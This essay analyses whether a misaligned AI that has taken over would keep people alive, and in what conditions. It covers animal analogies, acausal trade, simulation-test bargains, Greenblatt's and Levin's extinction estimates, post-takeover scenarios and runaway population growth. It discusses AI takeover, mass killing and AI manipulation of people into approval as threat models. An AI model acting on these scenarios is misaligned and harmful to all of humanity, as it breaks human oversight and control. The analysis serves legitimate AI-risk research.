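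Many of the horses lived out their lives anyway. Csorba reports that federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, though the share had risen to 49 per cent by 1956. Farmers often kept their old animals after buying a tractor, partly because they were fond of them. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts the number of horses in the United States today at around 6.65 million, up from a low of 4.5 million in 1959. Soares thinks horses remain because some people like having them around, a reason an indifferent AI would not have for keeping people.

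## What could make an AI keep people alive?

An AI that had taken over might keep people alive for even a weak reason, because sparing humanity would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It could care about people far less than people care about horses and still spare them. It might have picked up some concern for people during training, or it might find them interesting. It might keep them alive to impress aliens or to trade with them. It might also spare people because someone it can never meet might reward it for doing so, or because it suspects that it is inside a test.

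### Could training leave an AI slightly kind?

Christiano thinks an AI is quite likely to have a little kindness, by which he means caring about what weaker creatures want and helping them get it. People have some of this, even towards cows, and he guesses that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on it. A trillionth would be about $100 a year for the whole world.

One argument starts from the fact that people, the only minds we have seen with so many different desires, turned out kind without anybody intending it. A mind with many desires has many chances for one of them to be kind, and a tiny amount of kindness takes so few resources that competition would be unlikely to eliminate it. AI training might even encourage kindness, because AIs learn by imitating people and developers reward them for seeming kind.

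Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details. Evolution favoured kindness only because it tended to go with reproductive success, and a very different mind with other details would probably end up with something people wouldn't recognise as niceness. Yudkowsky has listed about ten such details, including our ancestors' need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano thinks the list supports his own side, because if ten separate features each made people a bit kinder, other minds would probably have a few such features of their own.

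He takes another difference more seriously. Evolution shaped people's kindness before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer. If kindness lowered the AI's scores, further training could remove that kindness.

Soares also doubts that a slightly kind AI would be kind in the right way. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them grow into wiser beings who understood friendship. An AI with some regard for people might likewise improve them beyond recognition, or it might grant all their wishes, including ones that ruin them. Christiano answers that a kind helper would try something else if creatures plainly hated its help, and that it wouldn't need a complete theory of what people want to notice that they don't want to be killed. The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned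 AI would keep people alive but warp them instead of killing them.

Soares's argument gives more reason to doubt that people would have good lives than to doubt that they would stay alive. One of the easiest things an AI could learn from human writing is that people want to live. But nobody has shown that an AI that knew this would care about it.

### People as history or data

An AI might keep people alive to study them or to preserve its own past. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky reply that a superintelligence could learn about the world without feeling curious, just as a chess program wins without a drive to win. They add that if it did value interesting things, it could probably turn the matter and energy that people use into something it found more interesting. If it valued its history, it could store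 a record of how the atoms in people's brains were arranged instead of keeping them alive.

The point about records is the hardest to answer. Living people, unlike records, keep doing new things, and an AI with a historian's interests might want to see what they did next. But it could learn a lot from a few thousand people, or from a simulation, so curiosity is a poor reason for keeping eight billion alive.

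### Aliens as customers or judges

Records of people might become valuable if the AI met aliens. In the most plausible survival story Soares and Yudkowsky know of, an AI's probes reach a distant civilisation, which buys a copy of the records and runs digital humans for its own purposes. They don't consider this a happy ending. The prospect of a sale also gives the AI no reason to keep anyone alive until then.

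Living people might be more useful to an AI as evidence of its good character. Aliens might refuse to cooperate with an AI that had killed its makers, or might punish it. Suppose the AI saw a one in a million chance of meeting aliens who would take away a thousandth of its resources for killing people. Its expected loss from killing them would be a billionth of its resources, which is at least as much as it would probably lose by sparing them. Killing people is also irreversible, so an AI that was unsure might prefer to wait.

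However, aliens would find the evidence hard to check. An AI could kill everyone and forge a record of their happy lives. Even real survivors would prove little, since sparing them took so few resources. The aliens might also be misaligned AIs that had killed their own makers and saw nothing wrong with it. Matolcsi (2024) estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years from Earth, since a closer one would have arrived already. If both sides spread at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years, and the AI would have to look after people that long to have living witnesses.

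A reader of Redwood Research's notes on takeover gives only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that aliens would give an AI a reason to keep people alive. To offer an AI something in exchange for human survival, aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, and not feel that a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for it.

### Payment from people it will never meet

People on Earth might try to bargain with the AI, but Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people who could no longer punish it. Some researchers have therefore looked for agents elsewhere that might give the AI something it wants in return for keeping people alive. This would happen through acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

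Suppose Ada and Ben live on planets so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Ada wants there to be orchards and Ben wants there to be whales, and neither minds where. Ada's planet is mostly ocean, so a year's work there produces either one orchard or ten whales. Ben's is mostly dry land, and the same work produces either ten orchards or one whale. If each works only for what they want themselves, the two planets will have one orchard and one whale between them after a year. If each works for what the other wants, there will be ten of each.

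Ada and Ben can't make a contract, but they may understand each other's thinking well enough to predict what the other will do. Ada should raise whales if she predicts that Ben will plant orchards only for someone who raises whales. If she expects him to plant orchards whatever she does, she can do better by planting one too, for a total of eleven. The trade therefore works only if each choice depends on the other.

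An AI that has taken over Earth and wants paperclips might spare people as part of a trade. Some physicists think that quantum events split the world into many branches, and in some branches people may have built an AI that serves them. Those people could fill a few of their planets with paperclips in exchange for an AI in a branch like ours sparing its own humans. The trade would work only if the AI cared about paperclips in places it will never see.

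Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough to trade. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of building AI safely may not know whether the problem is so easy that nearly all branches succeed or so hard that nearly all fail, so the share that succeed need not be a fifth. Suppose success from here would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. Failed branches would then outweigh successful ones by about 4 × 10²² to one. With 20 billion galaxies of 250 billion stars each, the reachable universe has about 5 × 10²¹ stars, so even if the survivors offered all of them, they could not secure one star for each failed branch.

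Matolcsi asks why only branches that split off from now on should count. Fifty years ago, small accidents could still change who would be born, and Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses then might well lead to a civilisation that succeeds. But he adds that this civilisation would have an enormous number of lost worlds to help besides ours. Matolcsi thinks that only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters, and he expects people to be willing to give up about a ten-millionth of their resources. If sparing people delays the AI by one month, a loss of one part in 60 billion, the trade could work even if successful branches had only a six-thousandth of the weight of failed ones.

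The survivors might still prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi fears that he would feel this way once he and his friends were safe, which is why he wants to promise now. One reader of his essay says that nobody can bind people who will live after the danger has passed, and compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all future wealth on comic books. Another reader replies that a young AI won't know whether the survivors will keep the promise either. It may still accept a large enough offer, even if it thinks the chance is only one half. Soares expects the AI to get other offers too, such as one from an AI in another branch that will make paperclips if this one makes staples.

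### What if the AI thinks it is being tested?

Matolcsi finds the same bargain easier to understand as a test. If people succeed in building an AI that serves them, they later run many simulations of civilisations about to build one, and watch what a misaligned AI does whenever it takes over inside a simulation. The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed it on a message board, and Bostrom later called it "anthropic capture".

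To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building dangerous rivals and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own program so that it lets people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the testers give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

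An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it gives to being in one. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if this is a test and loses one if it isn't, so it should spare them if:

10*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* > 1/11

An AI has enough reason to keep people alive if it sees a chance of just over 9 per cent (1/11) that its world is a test, as long as the testers offer ten times what it expects to lose by sparing people. Matolcsi admits that the main loss may be the delay to its expansion, which on Ord's figures amounts to about three galaxies a year, so the testers would have to offer far more than ten planets. Once the AI has rewritten itself so that it can no longer want to harm people, it is free to settle the galaxy, and the change still holds when it eventually becomes certain that its world is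 real.

Soares thinks the AI would know sooner than that. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build today, and a real stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades, for instance, would be hard to fake. But the testers in this story control whole galaxies and could even tamper with the AI's reasoning.

Another critic points out that an AI could, after winning, run simulations of its own that reward young AIs for ignoring people. Matolcsi expects people to offer larger rewards than the AI would, because many people would give ten planets to save one Earth, but an AI that only wants as many planets as possible would never give up ten to gain one.

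Soares also argues that the number of simulations makes no difference. An AI that adds up its results across all worlds will consider the total reward, however many copies of it the testers run. Matolcsi accepts this for that sort of AI but suspects that the first AI to take over may reason more simply, by estimating how likely it is to be in a test.

The reasoning could therefore sway an AI that took such arguments seriously, but many shrewd people never would, and an AI might not either. It might also imagine other testers who wanted to see it behave ruthlessly. Matolcsi claims only that the idea counts against putting the chance that the AI kills literally everyone above 80 per cent. He doesn't expect it to prevent deaths during the takeover, when an AI might use weapons of mass destruction to improve its chance of winning.

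### When a little concern is too little

The reader who doubted that aliens would pay also gives a numerical example of slight concern for people. The AI loses one point for every person it kills, gains 1,000 points for every star it uses itself, and gains 10 for every star it lets people have. It would never give people a star. But if it killed all 8 billion people, it would lose as many points as it gains from using 8 million stars, so it seems to have a strong reason to let them live.

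Yet this AI would wait less than six minutes for their sake. The expansion of space puts three galaxies out of reach each year. If they are as large as ours, a month's delay loses about 60 billion stars. To wait that long, the AI would have to value each person as much as about eight stars. An AI could therefore care enough about people to give up one solar system for them, but far too little to wait a month.

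The more impatient an AI is, the more it would have to care about people to keep them alive. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes, warns that very slight concern may not be enough if the AI thinks a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of everything it wants. An AI would reach that point if it valued each year's results only 0.0012 per cent less than the previous year's. At that rate, a result delayed by about 58,000 years would still be worth half as much, so an AI could be far more patient than any human and still be too impatient. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what they would gain comes late, and more likely to accept a deal.

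A race between AIs has a similar effect, because even a short pause to protect people could let a rival win. An AI would have to care a great deal about people to take that risk. The AIs could all agree to pause, but only if they trusted one another.

An AI might also never get round to keeping people alive. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never pursue tiny aims well when those aims are unrelated to their main work, even if they take very few resources. He thinks an AI already managing a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considers such neglect possible but unlikely.

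Finally, the AI might care about something that only resembles people. Developers often train AIs on human approval, and the same reader imagines one that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who constantly praise its work. Such an AI could get all the praise it wanted without keeping any real people alive.

### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Greenblatt turns these considerations into rough probabilities, on the assumption that misaligned AIs have taken over. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own values or because somebody else would pay them. He puts the chance that slight concern would fail at about 20 per cent, then lowers it to 15 because the AIs might care about people a lot. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore:

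0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

That leaves a 28 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt lowers this to about 25 per cent because some AIs may not want to expand quickly, including a 15 per cent chance that everyone dies. He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
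| The AIs actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | A further 4% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average, including the cases where everyone dies |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. Adding them slightly overstates the total, because humanity can die out only once. If the causes were independent, the total would be between 22 and 23 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die from all causes. That adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so about half of all people die on average.

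Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's estimate, expects a takeover to kill about 89 per cent of people on average. Levin starts from all possible futures, including those without a takeover, and gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant. There is an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. The figure of 89 per cent follows if every takeover belongs to the first two groups and the middle group loses half its people:

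(29 + 8 × ½) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

This excludes takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If they made up 10 of the 63 points, the average would fall to about 70 per cent.

Levin thinks the middle outcomes are unlikely because people would fight back once they saw what was coming. Either they would stop the AI early or it would destroy their ability to resist, and defences that hold for a long time can collapse all at once. Levin compares this to fatal airliner crashes, roughly half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill a share in the middle range. The comparison is weak because nobody in a crash can decide to stop it halfway. An AI that had disarmed people could guard them, as Shulman suggests, and would have much less reason to go on killing. Levin's argument is stronger for an AI that is still fighting for control. Levin also expects a rogue AI to be erratic, as today's AIs often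 are when they defy people, so it might not consider the advantages of sparing anyone.

Soares and Yudkowsky are close to certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone, though they say they expect this "only mostly". They disagree with Greenblatt mainly about his 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people. The reader who imagined the praise-loving AI puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, counting payment from aliens and other branches. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power and no such motive would end up killing everyone, so replacing his figure with the reader's raises the chance of extinction from about 25 per cent to nearly 90. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of survival. Soares thinks most people would count themselves as dead if only a scan of their brain survived, whereas Greenblatt counts people as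 alive if they agreed to become uploads.

All these numbers are judgements, with no experiment or historical record to support them. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and sets aside the possibility that our world is a simulation. He also counts only extinctions within 300 years of the takeover. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would get 150 light years from Earth in that time, and the far edge of the galaxy's disc is 76,000 light years away. Even if the risk of extinction then fell to one in a thousand per century, people would have about a one in five chance of surviving until the probes reached that edge.

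## What kinds of life might people be left with?

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that people would probably be better off domesticated than wild, because owners on the whole treat their animals kindly. He thought the machines would also have a reason to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. He admitted that machines might eventually reproduce by themselves but thought this very remote. Self-replicating probes would do that, so an AI that could use them to settle other stars would no longer have this reason to be kind.

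It's hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. He ends his letter by demanding the destruction of every machine. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) repeats the comparison with horses and dogs but calls it "so dishonourable a future", and that May he wrote to Charles Darwin that the novel's chapter on machines only showed how someone could defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity. The comparison is still useful, partly because it raises a problem Butler barely touched on. He thought people might even improve under domestication, but owners breed animals to suit themselves, and the changes that turned wolves into corgis might not be improvements from a wolf's point of view.

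### Retirement on Earth

The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a much better position for people in *The Age of Robots* (1993). Robots do all the work, and taxes on the robot companies pay everyone a pension from birth. Only people can vote. The companies' software has laws built into it, and companies that obey the laws join forces against any that don't.

Moravec reserves Earth for people content to stay human. They may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up their pension, their vote, their legal standing as a human being and their home on Earth. In return, they get complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a homestead there. Moravec suggests that voters might let them leave behind a copy of themselves, altered so that it prefers to stay.

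Moravec takes the Gulf oil states as a hopeful example, because they have shared their wealth widely among their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues take states that live on oil as a warning. Parts of Moravec's own account support that warning. His companies compete for customers by studying human psychology, until they can steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The companies would therefore be influencing the voters who are supposed to control them.

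A worse danger comes from space, where a research station whose parent robot company fails is left without supervision and can rewrite its built-in laws. Such stations compete with one another and with the former humans, and they develop faster than anything on Earth. In *Superhumanism*, an interview with Charles Platt published in 1995, Moravec said that these machines would eventually want Earth for themselves and that he didn't think humanity would last long afterwards. He therefore didn't expect the reserve he had proposed to survive. This didn't trouble him, because he saw the robots as humanity's children and expected them to re-create people in simulations out of interest in their own past.

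### Citizens, exhibits and records

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). Under a "benevolent dictator", an AI enforces strict rules and most people approve. A "protector god" makes people happy while hiding so well that many doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that let them feel in control of their lives. A "zookeeper" keeps some people alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In these summaries, the dictator and the zookeeper differ mainly in what people think of them, and an AI that can change what people think could remove that difference.

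Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the comfortable end of this range, where technology has solved every practical problem. People would lose their jobs, and also some of their reasons for doing other things. Exercise would have less point if a pill kept you fit, and parents might wonder why they should raise a child themselves when a robot would do it better. Bostrom thinks plenty would still be worth doing, such as games with goals that people set for themselves, or things that matter because a particular person does them, like keeping a promise to a friend.

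Some of Tegmark's futures include uploads, who live alongside ordinary people and superintelligences. An upload would suit a spacefaring civilisation because it could travel as a radio signal and would not need a planet. But whoever ran its computer could pause, copy or edit the upload without its knowledge.

An AI could also store people's minds and seldom run them. In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and robots scan the victims' brains and keep the scans for study or revival. Suppose an AI ran each stored mind for one week every thousand years. A person would then take about four million years to live another 80 years, and would notice the gaps only from how much had changed between one week and the next.

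In the same ending, the AIs also engineer living, humanlike creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves. The creatures sit in something like offices, look at reports of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. The AIs make them to satisfy their own remaining drive for this kind of approval.

Finally, humanity might end without anyone dying early. In Tegmark's "descendants" scenario, AIs replace people but give them a graceful exit, and people come to feel like proud parents. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates how many people a takeover would kill, but leaves out cases in which everyone lives a normal lifespan and human civilisation then ends.

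The table compares these outcomes. Where their inventors don't answer a question, it gives the answer that seems to fit best.

| Outcome | How many people live? | May they have children? | May they leave? | What do they decide? | What protects them if the AI changes its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's reserve | Billions | Yes | Yes, if they give up their rights on Earth | Taxes, pensions and laws | Laws built into robot companies, which machines in space can rewrite |
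| Comfortable citizens under an AI government | Perhaps everyone | If the AI allows it | If the AI allows it | Their private lives | Nothing |
| Zoo | Some | If the keeper wants more | No | Very little | Nothing |
| Uploads who own property | As many as can pay for computing | Yes, if they can pay | Yes, as data | Their own affairs | Property rights, while the AIs respect them |
| Stored records | None, except when the AI runs them | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
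| Altered creatures | As many as the AI wants | The AI makes them | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Graceful exit | Fewer each generation, then none | Few or none | Perhaps | Their own affairs | Nothing |

Leaving Earth would give people some protection that doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill. People scattered among many stars would be harder to remove than people on one planet, at least if they left before the AI had claimed everything around them. Moravec warns that if people wait too long to leave, machines already in space may absorb them as soon as they arrive.

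### Why the AI's motive matters

How many people an AI kept alive, and in what conditions, would depend on why it kept them. An AI that wanted specimens to study might keep only a few thousand. It might not want them to be happy, since a researcher can also learn from how people behave when they are frightened or bereaved.

An AI that respected people's wishes would have to find out what they were. A contributor to the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues that most people trying to help a weaker species would consult it, learn that it didn't want to die, and so not kill it. An AI that consulted people would also find that they disagree. Some would want Moravec's quiet Earth and others would want to be uploaded and sent to Tau Ceti, so putting everyone in the same kind of habitat would overrule many of them, however pleasant the habitat was.

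An AI that wanted approval might find it easier to change people than to please them. It could start with something less drastic than breeding office creatures, such as favouring the children of contented parents or becoming very good at persuasion.

Suppose a thousand people ask to move to Tau Ceti. An AI that collects specimens lets them go unless it would be left with too few. An AI that respects their wishes builds the ship or tells them honestly why it can't. An AI that wants approval persuades them that they never really wanted to go. All three might have seemed equally kind before the request, so people could learn little about which AI they had from a few centuries of good treatment.

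### Reserves and colonies

Wildlife reserves show that a powerful species will sometimes leave land to weaker ones that can't defend it. People now protect about 17 per cent of the world's land, a far more generous share than the one two-billionth of the Sun's light that Earth receives. But people depend on the living world for food, clean water and much of their medicine, and a superintelligence might not need it at all.

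Wardens also look after populations more than individuals. Between 1967 and 1994, wardens in South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants to keep the population at around 7,000, which was a success by the park's standards. An AI could preserve humanity in the same way, with limits on births or something worse. Soares writes in the comments on his essay that people who decided to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the landscape to their taste. He thinks an AI that did the same to people would leave a facsimile of humanity.

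The analogy also fails because people, unlike elephants, could ask for better treatment and build a rival to the AI. The AI should find it easier to treat people well if they can say what they want, but their ability to build a rival gives it a reason to restrict what they learn and own.

The history of colonised peoples is closer in this respect, since they could speak, bargain and fight. It also shows that land promised to a people as a reserve may stop being safe once somebody else wants what is in it. In 1868 the US government guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, and in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there, it took the land back. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

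The comparison with colonisation may be too gloomy in one respect, because colonisers usually wanted the land that people were living on, whereas an AI with a galaxy would have little need of Earth. But it is too hopeful about what happens later. Colonised peoples learned their rulers' languages and methods, found allies among them, and could make colonial rule too expensive to keep up. Most of the colonies in Africa and Asia became independent within a few decades of the Second World War. Colonised peoples could catch up because they had the same kind of mind as their rulers, but people could not catch up with a superintelligence unless it let them, perhaps by uploading them and improving their minds.

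### Would safe confinement be a catastrophe?

Suppose the AI keeps its word, and ten billion people live well in the Solar System for as long as the Sun allows, while the AI uses everything else for something no person cares about. This future would probably count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definitions, even though nobody in it would ever have to be hungry or afraid.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An AI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so even the end of humanity might count only under the second part of the definition. Safe confinement could also count under that part, because it would prevent nearly everything people might have done. In *The Precipice*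 (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If whoever takes a galaxy first can hold it, as the arguments about defence dominance suggest, the loss would probably be permanent.

Goff (2025) summarises Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In "permanent stagnation", civilisation survives but its technology stays far below what is possible. Tegmark's "gatekeeper", an AI that prevents any rival superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can, would cause this by stopping technology from advancing past a certain point. In "flawed realisation", civilisation reaches the highest level of technology but in an irredeemably flawed way. A rich and comfortable reserve fits this class better, though Goff points out that what counts as flawed is necessarily subjective.

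*Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word "existential" suggests only extinction. It argues that most ethical views would make preventing extinction a priority, and treats the importance of preventing stagnation as a separate question. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) asks whether the definition of existential catastrophe should refer to lost potential or lost expected value. For example, if the AI had a one in a thousand chance of someday handing back the galaxies, people would still have their potential, since the best future would remain possible, but 99.9 per cent of its expected value would be gone.

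Shulman and Soares disagreed about how much this matters to people. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman argues that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the wider universe. He thinks that telling people AI will almost certainly kill everyone, if that is false, misleads them about what they care about most. He compares it to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

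Soares replies that he mainly wants the future of the physical universe to be wonderful. He agrees that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means it will be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely. He also doubts that most people care mainly about themselves and those they love. He grants that many say they do when asked, but guesses they would realise on reflection that they were mistaken.

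Shulman's point about honesty holds whichever of them is right about what people want. He also has better evidence on that question, since people spend much more on their families than on the distant future, and nobody can observe what everyone would want after ideal reflection. He adds that an AI could easily avoid confining people so tightly, because even a small share of its resources would give them advanced technology and more than one star. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. People who owned that much would hardly feel confined, though on Bostrom's and Ord's definitions they might still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

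A simple calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. It divides everything a person cares about into two parts, people living well and the good use of the wider universe. Extinction loses both, while safe confinement loses only the second. The last two columns use the previous section's two figures for the chance of extinction after a takeover, 25 and 90 per cent, and assume that everyone is safely confined otherwise.

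| Weight on people living well | Loss from safe confinement | Expected loss if extinction has a 25% chance | Expected loss if extinction has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 33% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Whether people survive a takeover makes almost no difference to somebody with Soares's priorities (bottom row), but for the people Shulman describes (top row), extinction nearly triples the loss. In his notes on takeover for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thinks that on typical worldviews, whether extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 per cent likely probably shouldn't change what you do much. That follows easily from the bottom row. It can also be true in the top row, because losing a third of everything you care about, even if people survive, is already a very strong reason to prevent a takeover.

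However, the weights may change. A couple who care only about their own family have no use for another galaxy today, but they may want their children to be free to have children, and those children may want the same for their own.

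## What happens if people want to go on multiplying and spreading?

At first, the freedom to have children uses almost nothing that a spacefaring AI could want. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and that is enough for everyone now alive. But if the population grows by 1 per cent a year and each person goes on using the same amount, people will need *M* times as much after this many years:

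years = ln *M* ÷ ln 1.01

People would go from using Earth's share of sunlight to using the Sun's whole output in about 2,160 years. They would need the output of all the galaxy's 250 billion stars only about 2,640 years later, although light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. After another 2,380 years, they would need all 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Years until people need the Sun's whole output | Years until they need the whole galaxy's |
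|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 215,000 | 478,000 |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 21,500 | 47,800 |
| 1% | 70 years | 2,160 | 4,800 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1,090 | 2,410 |

Living frugally makes little difference. Even if people started from only the 800 gigawatts that their bodies run on, growth of 1 per cent a year would bring their power use to the Sun's whole output in about 3,400 years.

Settlers can't claim new stars fast enough to keep up indefinitely with a population that grows by a fixed percentage each year. If they spread out from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, after *t* years they hold a sphere whose volume is proportional to *t*³, so each year their territory grows by a fraction of 3/*t*. That is 10 per cent a year after 30 years, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Faster ships would give them a bigger sphere, but its percentage growth rate would be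 the same, so after 300 years it would still grow more slowly than a population growing by 1 per cent a year.

The settlers would have a lot of spare room by then, so the shortage would come later. Near the Sun there is roughly one star for every 250 cubic light years. At that density, settlers who left today would run short in a little over 4,000 years if they travelled at the speed of light, and in about 3,500 years at a tenth of that speed. After that, people would need to have fewer children, die sooner or live on less, and no AI could prevent this, however much it cared about them.

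### Would people keep growing in number?

Present trends suggest that people won't want to go on multiplying. The UN's latest projections date from 2024, and Our World in Data (2026) was still using them in August. The UN expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly later and higher peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses UN data, puts annual growth at 0.83 per cent this year, falling to 0.5 per cent by 2046.

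If the population levelled off for good, an AI could support everyone indefinitely with a tiny part of its resources. The UN's model assumes that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, assume instead that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have many or few children. Under this assumption, average fertility rises again because large families produce more of the next generation.

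The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* explains that the model rests on the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

For example, suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three. The average is two, but three-quarters of the children grow up in three-child families, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. The difference of 0.5 is the selection differential. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation will have 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.15 children per couple. *How Long Will Population Fall?* reports that Collins and Page find a similar effect for the whole world using the same heritability. In their projection, fertility starts to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, instead of 1.82. A population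 needs about 2.1 to replace itself.

*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* gives two reasons for doubt. Groups with large families are having fewer children too, and some have already fallen below replacement. Children from large families also don't always have large families themselves. If couples in a group have three children each but only 60 per cent of those children have large families, each couple leaves 1.8 successors and the group shrinks. If couples have six children and 85 per cent of them do the same, each couple leaves more than five successors and the group grows.

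These doubts are reasonable for the next century or two, but over thousands of years a single exception could be enough. A group of one million people growing by 1 per cent a year would catch up with a steady population of ten billion in about 930 years. Nobody knows whether any group's customs would last that long, especially if its children could see how everyone else lived.

Longer lives would make population growth easier. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) includes "extreme longevity" among the things advanced AI could give people. Long lives alone don't produce endless growth. If nobody died but each couple had only one child, the population would never more than double. But if each couple kept having one child every hundred years, the population would grow by nearly 0.5 per cent a year, even though only about one couple in ten would have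 a child in any given decade.

### Minds that can copy themselves

The population could grow much faster if it included digital minds, meaning uploads or AIs that count morally in their own right. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be copied exactly, and as fast as somebody can supply the hardware. Each copy is mature from the start, whereas people need nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it. The number of digital minds can keep growing as long as new ones earn enough to pay for their hardware. If it doubled every year, a population that used all the sunlight reaching Earth would need the Sun's whole output 31 years later, and the whole galaxy's 38 years after that.

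Digital minds might also live on much less than people do. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so a person would use 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. This would make it hard to keep a promise to support everybody equally. Suppose a government can pay out ten times what ten billion people need, and divides it equally between them and a million digital minds that double in number every year. After 17 years, the payment is too small to keep a person alive. After 24 years, it is too small to keep a digital mind running.

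People could lose political control in the same way, since the copies would soon have nearly all the votes. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". By their argument, people would have centuries to work out such rules for ordinary human families, but about 20 years for minds whose numbers double every year.

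### Why the fastest spreaders might win

Even if nearly everyone chose to stop growing, the few who didn't might take most of the unclaimed stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who want different things and can act on their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.

A colony at the frontier might launch 1,000 probes, of which one in a hundred survives to found a new colony, giving it ten successors. Another colony also launches 1,000 but sends them further before they stop, so only one in 500 survives, but its two successors are now ahead of the other ten. Somebody can always give up some growth for more speed, until each frontier colony has only one successor on average. By then, the frontier belongs to settlers who care above all about staying in front, because anyone who stops to build a pleasant society falls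 behind.

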